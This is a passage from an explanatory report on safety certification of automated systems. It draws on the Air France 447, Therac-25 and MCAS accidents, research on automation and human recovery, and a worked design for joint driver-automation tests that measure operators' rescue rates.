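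The BEA also found that the messages on the aircraft's monitoring display did not let the crew quickly identify the blocked probes or find the right procedure, a finding the NTSB noted in its report on the MAX. The BEA asked EASA to consider a dedicated warning for this situation. By February 2019, that recommendation had been closed, with EASA's response rated only "partially adequate". The BEA also asked EASA to review how stall warnings work when the measured speed is very low.

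Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control, so there was some reason to assume that pilots could manage the failure. The BEA criticised how routine this assumption had become in the safety model. Designers expected a crew to stabilise the aircraft first, then diagnose the problem and choose the right procedure, but the crew of flight 447 did not stabilise the aircraft.

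| | Air France 447 |
|---|---|
| What tests and analysis showed about the machine | The probes met the icing standards of the time, and the autopilot disconnected when the speeds disagreed |
| What designers assumed about the person | The crew would stabilise the aircraft, recognise the loss of speed readings and follow the procedure |
| Which interaction nobody adequately tested | A surprised crew in a deep stall, with a warning that stopped and returned as the nose moved |

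A flight test of this situation would have been extremely dangerous, and simulators of the time did not reproduce a deep stall accurately. The A330 was certified in 1993, long before Europe adopted its version of 25.1302, so the accident is weak evidence about how well the present rule works. It does strongly suggest that full authority is of little use to a pilot who has lost track of what the aircraft is doing.

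### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a 1980s radiation therapy machine that predated today's standards for medical software, usability and risk management. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), obtained US clearance by showing that the machine was equivalent to earlier ones. The earlier machines had independent hardware interlocks to prevent overdoses, but in the Therac-25 AECL replaced many of these with software. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died.

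Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the Therac-25 radiation therapy accidents in a 1993 paper. In one fault, an operator typed the wrong treatment mode and quickly corrected it. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction completed within that time. The screen then showed the correct treatment while the equipment was in a dangerous state. Experienced operators were more likely to trigger the fault because they typed faster.

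The machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54". The manual did not explain what this meant for the patient, and the dose display indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator could continue by pressing one key. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 pauses on some days, so pressing the key had become routine. In one accident in Texas, the operator continued and the patient received a second overdose.

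AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, with no convincing basis for such a small number.

| | Therac-25 |
|---|---|
| What AECL showed about the machine | Hardware failure rates, in an analysis that excluded software errors |
| What AECL assumed about the person | Operators would enter treatments correctly and know when it was safe to continue |
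| Which interaction nobody tested | Fast corrections by an experienced operator, followed by an unclear message and an easy way to resume |

Today, a manufacturer would have to assess the software and validate critical tasks with users. Those tests would have a good chance of revealing that operators did not understand the message, but they could still miss the editing fault if the participants were new to the machine and typed slowly.

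### Three accidents and the airline safety record

These cases show how separate evidence can fail, but not how often it does. They were chosen because people died and investigators spent years finding out why. A study of every approved system, including those that pilots and nurses had controlled successfully for decades, would make such failures look much rarer.

Airliners have an excellent safety record. In the letter accompanying its findings, JATR gave a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. US airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. That period of exceptional safety ended in January 2025, when a regional airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, but flying remained very safe.

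Crash rates also differ widely between aircraft, which the average does not show. The MAX had made fewer than a million flights when regulators grounded it, so its two crashes gave it a crash rate at least five times the worldwide rate.

The safety record depends on training, maintenance, air traffic control and the lessons of earlier crashes, as well as separate testing. To find out how often assumptions about operators are wrong, researchers would need to count the failures that operators corrected as well as the ones they did not, but many corrected failures leave little trace. If the Lion Air aircraft had received a working sensor after its flight on 28 October, its log would have contained only a few faulty readings, with no mention of the stick shaker or of the captain switching off the stabiliser motor.

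## Testing the person and the automation together

A reliable machine and a capable operator can still make an unreliable pair, because the operator's performance depends on how the machine behaves and how it fails. Separate tests measure how often the machine fails and how often operators correct failures under test conditions. An assessor can combine the two figures only if operators would correct the machine's failures in service at the same rate as in the tests.

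Suppose a machine fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours. The *rescue rate* is the share of those failures that the operator corrects before they cause harm. In a trial, operators who know that a failure is coming rescue 99%, which implies one accident per million hours. If surprised operators in service rescue only 70%, there will be thirty accidents per million hours, even if the separate tests of the machine and the operators were both accurate.

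| | Failures per million hours | Rescue rate | Unrescued failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forewarned operators | 100 | 99% | 1 |
| Surprised operators | 100 | 70% | 30 |
| A machine ten times more reliable, with less practised operators | 10 | 90% | 1 |

In the last row, failures are ten times rarer than in the first, but operators miss ten times the share of them, which cancels out the improvement to the machine. Bainbridge's argument gives a reason to expect some loss of this kind, but no estimate of its size.

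The rescue rate also varies with the type of failure. Suppose 90 of the 100 failures set off an alarm and operators rescue 99% of those, while the other ten are silent and operators rescue half. About six failures per million hours then go unrescued, and a trial that used only failures with alarms would miss the five that are silent.

An operator can also cause an accident by overriding a machine that was working correctly. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of workshops, that coordination between an autonomous system and its operator may introduce additional sources of failure. The separate files on the operator and the machine would not normally include such failures.

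### Whether more automation makes recovery worse

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant the machine did more within a stage of the work or took over a later stage. Effect sizes had been published for few of the experiments, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1.

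| As automation increased | Experiments with data | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and the person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to improve routine work and worsen recovery from a breakdown. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Six experiments compared automation that only supplied or analysed information with automation that also helped to choose or carry out the action. The pattern was much stronger in these experiments, with figures of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. But only two of the six measured recovery, so the −0.90 rests on less evidence than the number of experiments suggests.

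The meta-analysis gives reasonable evidence for the direction of the effect in laboratory tasks. It can't provide a rescue rate, because rankings discard the size of each difference. Its measure of recovery covered only complete breakdowns, which are probably easier to notice than partial or misleading failures. The participants were students in all but four experiments.

That last limitation led to a dispute. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. The crews followed procedures on paper or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness improved with more automation, and the researchers found no effect on how well crews handled failures.

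They had described this and three related studies in a talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). In an experiment at the French power company EDF, increasing the automation of procedures made routine work more efficient but had no measurable effect on performance after a failure. Most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone instead of in crews.

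Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They pointed out that each condition had only eight crews, which may have been too few to detect a difference. The awareness test measured whether crews knew which plant readings were important, but not whether they knew the current values, which operators need too. Operators also reported more difficulties from being out of the loop as automation increased.

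Their best objection is that the nuclear experiment tested a fault in the plant, whereas operator credit usually concerns a fault in the automation itself. A valve failed to close, but the software that guided the crew kept working, so the result shows how well automation helps a crew handle a plant fault. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of control-room operators, used both kinds of fault. In one scenario the automatic pressure control failed and the operator had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In another the nitrogen supply failed and the operator had to switch to a backup. A trial of the supply failure alone would provide little evidence about the loss of automatic control.

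Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect in real workplaces is still unsettled. Jamieson and Skraaning had good reason to distrust predictions based on students, though their critics' doubts about this particular test were also reasonable. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 1985 warning that the human-performance data needed for such predictions "do not now exist, and they probably never will." Whichever side an assessor agrees with, no table gives the rescue rate for a new product, so someone has to measure it.

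### When the pair does worse than one member

In research on AI advice, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Automation is often installed because it does the routine task better than a person, so a certifier should take this loss seriously.

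Two tasks from one of the experiments show how little the separate scores can reveal about how the pair will perform. Both tasks had the same AI accuracy, interface and participant pool. The last column shows the pair's calculated score, assuming that their errors were independent and the person always recognised which answer was right.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together | Perfect use of both |
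|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

For the hotel reviews, involving a person made the result worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust the machine. They also found that giving people explanations or the AI's confidence level made no significant difference on average. A developer who adds a clear explanation therefore still needs to show that it improves the joint result.

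These experiments measured average performance over ordinary cases, often with people recruited online. They are strong evidence that an assessor can't calculate joint performance from separate scores for the person and the automation, but weak evidence about how a driver handles one dangerous failure after the automation has worked well for months.

### Driving studies from 2025 and 2026

In the overtaking experiment by George and colleagues, the automation made the same error, failing to detect a motorcyclist, whether drivers had haptic shared control or traded control. Drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations faster with shared control and kept a larger safety margin. Part of the difference in reaction time may be due to measurement, since the researchers defined a driver's response differently for each system. The difference in safety margin was smaller but does not have that problem.

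Drivers who reacted more slowly tended to say they had more control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. An applicant who submitted only the drivers' ratings could therefore present slow reactions as a success.

Changing what a car displays can also change the rescue rate. *Ozone* (2026), a paper on a platform for transport research, reports that adding a display raised the rate of successful emergency takeovers by about 8%. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied 48 drivers in a simulator. Each driver met six failures without any request to take over. Each saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, the car's planned path, both or neither. The boxes improved situation awareness the most, and the planned path improved trust the most. The analysis suggested that the displays improved takeovers by improving awareness.

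Trust and awareness can respond to different features, so a maker who tested only trust might choose the less useful display. The study is less informative about surprise, because drivers had good reason to expect another failure after the first.

Results from one car may not apply to another. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies found a poor level of mental workload under partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

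### Using STPA to find dangerous interactions

A joint test can cover only a few failures, so it matters which ones engineers choose. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, helps them find dangerous interactions, including ones in which no part has broken. It treats a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a person or computer, called the controller, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller's *process model* is its current picture of that process, held as beliefs by a person or as stored values by a computer.

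Leveson and John Thomas set out four steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). Engineers define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw the control loops, list the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out why each might occur.

A hypothetical car has lane-centring and cruise control. The loss to prevent is a collision, and the hazard is that the car drifts into an occupied lane. The driver and the computer can both steer. The driver gets feedback from the road, the feel of the wheel and a green symbol that means the steering assistance is on.

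| How a control action can be unsafe | The driver's steering correction |
|---|---|
| Nobody provides it | The driver does nothing as the car drifts |
| It causes a hazard | The driver fights a correct movement and swerves |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The driver steers back after the gap has closed |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The driver centres the car and lets go, and the computer steers it out again |

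The engineers then look for causes. A camera fault might shift the computer's estimate of the car's position, so the computer steers gently towards the next lane while the symbol stays green. The driver might think the car is making room for a lorry. If the driver corrects the steering and lets go, the computer still has the wrong position and repeats the movement, much as MCAS did after pilots released their trim switches. A list of broken parts might include the camera fault but miss that the car steers towards the next lane again once the driver lets go.

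STPA gives the testers a specific sequence to reproduce and a reason to continue the test after the first correction, but it doesn't estimate how often drivers would make these mistakes.

### Running the joint test

The engineers first work out how long the driver has to respond. Two cars, each 1.8 metres wide and centred in neighbouring lanes 3.6 metres wide, are 1.8 metres apart. If one drifts towards the other at 0.3 metres per second, they touch after six seconds. If a steering correction takes a second to stop the drift, the driver has five seconds to begin steering. The safety assessment gives the fault a controllability rating of C2, which assumes that at least 90% of drivers will avoid harm.

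**Choosing the failures.** A list of automation failures from the Halden Project (2024), an international nuclear research programme, includes missing functions, functions that start or stop inadvertently, and a poor division of work or authority between people and machines. For the car, the testers choose three failures:

- a misleading one, in which the car drifts while the symbol stays green
- a partial one, in which the steering assistance stops but cruise control continues, and the symbol turns grey without a sound
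- a complete one, in which both functions stop and an alarm sounds.

The complete failure is the easiest to stage but probably also the easiest to notice, so if the budget covers only one failure, the misleading one is the better choice.

The drivers in the test should be ordinary owners of different ages who have used the system for some months, long enough to become complacent. Each driver experiences only one failure, because a second would not surprise them as the first did.

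The drive should last at least an hour, with the automation working normally until the fault. Bainbridge wrote that people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little is happening, so a ten-minute trial could end before the driver's attention lapses. An hour can't reproduce months of reliable service, so the testers recruit experienced owners.

Researchers inject the failure without warning the driver, and they vary the timing between drivers. Some drivers complete the drive without a fault, which makes participants less likely to assume that something must go wrong. These drives also show how often people interfere with a working system. Researchers can state in the consent form that they will withhold some details until the end. The fault should occur only in a simulator or on a closed track.

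Each driver must face the same fault. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes a way to ensure this with a remotely supervised robot. The researchers recorded the robot's actions in advance, so every operator watched an identical run until they intervened. They stopped the simulation when the operator gave the robot a new waypoint. The car test has to continue after the driver intervenes, because the driver may correct the drift and then let go too soon.

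### Comparing the score with the assumption

The testers score detection, action and outcome separately. Suppose 40 drivers face the misleading failure, with these results:

| Stage | Drivers who succeed | Drivers lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the drift within five seconds | 34 | 6 |
| Begin the right correction within five seconds | 31 | 3 |
| Stay clear of the other car for the next minute | 28 | 3 |

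The rescue rate is 28 out of 40, or 70%. A test that ended at the first correction would have given 78%. If the true rate were 90%, the chance of a result this poor would be less than 1 in 2,000, so the C2 rating is not credible. The fault belongs in C3, which would raise the integrity level from C to D and require much stronger evidence about the machine.

The maker could change the design instead. If the computer stopped steering after a correction until the driver switched it on again, the last three drivers might have avoided the other car. That would raise the total to only 31 out of 40, which is still below 90%. The six who never noticed need a better cue, such as an alarm from a side radar that is independent of the camera. The maker would then have to repeat the test with new drivers and check that the radar does not produce so many false alarms that drivers start to ignore it.

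The assessor should ask for separate results for each failure. Forty successes with a loud alarm would raise the overall rescue rate to 85%, but they would not help a driver whose car drifts without an alarm.

### Checking the assumption in service

Drivers' responses may change as they get used to the car, so the maker has to check them again in service. But the dangerous fault may be too rare to study directly. In a fleet of 50,000 cars that each use the system for 200 hours a year, a fault that occurs once in 10 million hours would appear about once a year.

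Smaller mistakes can provide more data. Suppose worn lane markings make the car drift slightly once every 1,000 hours. The same fleet would produce 10,000 such events a year, and the maker could measure how long drivers take to correct them. If new owners typically take two seconds and owners with a year's experience take four, the five-second deadline is much harder for the experienced owners to meet. Drivers may respond differently to a dangerous drift, so the comparison is better evidence that drivers slow down with experience than of the rescue rate.

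The car should record these events automatically, using a sensor other than the camera under suspicion. Drivers can't report a drift they didn't notice, and they may see no reason to report one they corrected easily.

### Cost, small samples and realism

Cost is a serious objection. Testing three failures with forty drivers each requires 120 people, each driving for more than an hour, and the drives without a fault add to that. Airline crews cost much more. Makers can reduce the expense by testing only the failures for which the safety assessment relies on a person, and by using simulators they already have. Gideon and Ulrich report in *User Need Assessment Using Simulator Feature Framework* that full-scope simulators of new nuclear control rooms already support the human-factors reviews that regulators require.

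IFE, the Norwegian energy research institute, has three such simulators. Professional crews operate the simulated plants while researchers control the scenario and watch from a gallery. One simulator represents a hypothetical plant with 12 small reactors, so joint testing can begin before the plant is built. But the nuclear industry has far fewer designs to test than the car industry, and its costs are a poor guide to what a small device maker could afford.

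A joint test with ten people is worth doing because it can disprove a very high rescue rate, even though ten successes would not confirm one. If operators rescue 99% of failures, three or more misses would occur in only about one in 9,000 groups of ten. Training records can add to the evidence. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, collects data from controlled experiments with licensed operators, from their training scenarios and from novices, and it acknowledges that each source has weaknesses. For example, operators in training usually expect something to fail, so an assessor should not simply pool their results with those of surprised crews.

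Simulator realism is harder to judge because its effect can go either way. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (2025) describes a driving simulator that had a consumer steering wheel and pedals and did not move the driver. A driver who can't feel the car drift may respond later, but may also stay calmer than on a motorway because there is no real danger. The maker can repeat one failure with a smaller group on a test track and compare the response times. If drivers respond much later in the simulator, the missing motion may be the reason, and the simulator's rescue rate needs to be corrected or replaced.

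Participants who expect a failure bias the result more predictably, because their alertness usually makes the rescue rate look too good. George and colleagues warned their drivers, and Wang and colleagues gave each driver six failures. Even participants who get no warning know that they are in a study. This bias casts more doubt on a passed test than on a failed one, because if alert participants rescue only 70% of cases, the maker can hardly argue that ordinary drivers will manage 90%.

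### When separate tests are enough

An assessor can decide whether a joint test is needed by setting the rescue rate to zero in the safety calculation. Suppose the limit is one harmful failure per million hours. If the machine fails once in 10 million hours, it meets the limit without any help, so the safety case does not depend on the operator. If it fails once in 10,000 hours, it needs a rescue rate of at least 99%, and the maker should have to support that figure.

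Separate tests are also enough when no person could act in time, as when an airbag fires by mistake. The safety assessment should then give no credit for operator action. The maker may still need to test other things with users, such as whether drivers understand a warning light that means the airbag needs repair.

A full joint test may be unnecessary if a failure develops slowly, is easy to notice without relying on the automation, and leaves plenty of time to correct it. If a building's automatic heating stops on a mild day, the occupants will feel cold long before anyone comes to harm. An assessor could accept a design review and a simple check that the occupants can turn on the backup. This reasoning would not apply to an incubator, because a baby can't report the cold and a nurse may trust a false temperature reading.

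A regulator should require a joint test when the safety assessment relies on a person to prevent serious harm and a failure may surprise or mislead that person. This rule would cover the drifting car, the autothrottle that holds idle thrust, and the insulin system whose infusion set has come loose. Automation that keeps acting after the person intervenes needs particular attention, because the person's first correct action may not be enough.

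An update that makes the car's ordinary steering errors much rarer should also trigger a new test, even if the controls and displays stay the same, because drivers will get less practice correcting those errors.
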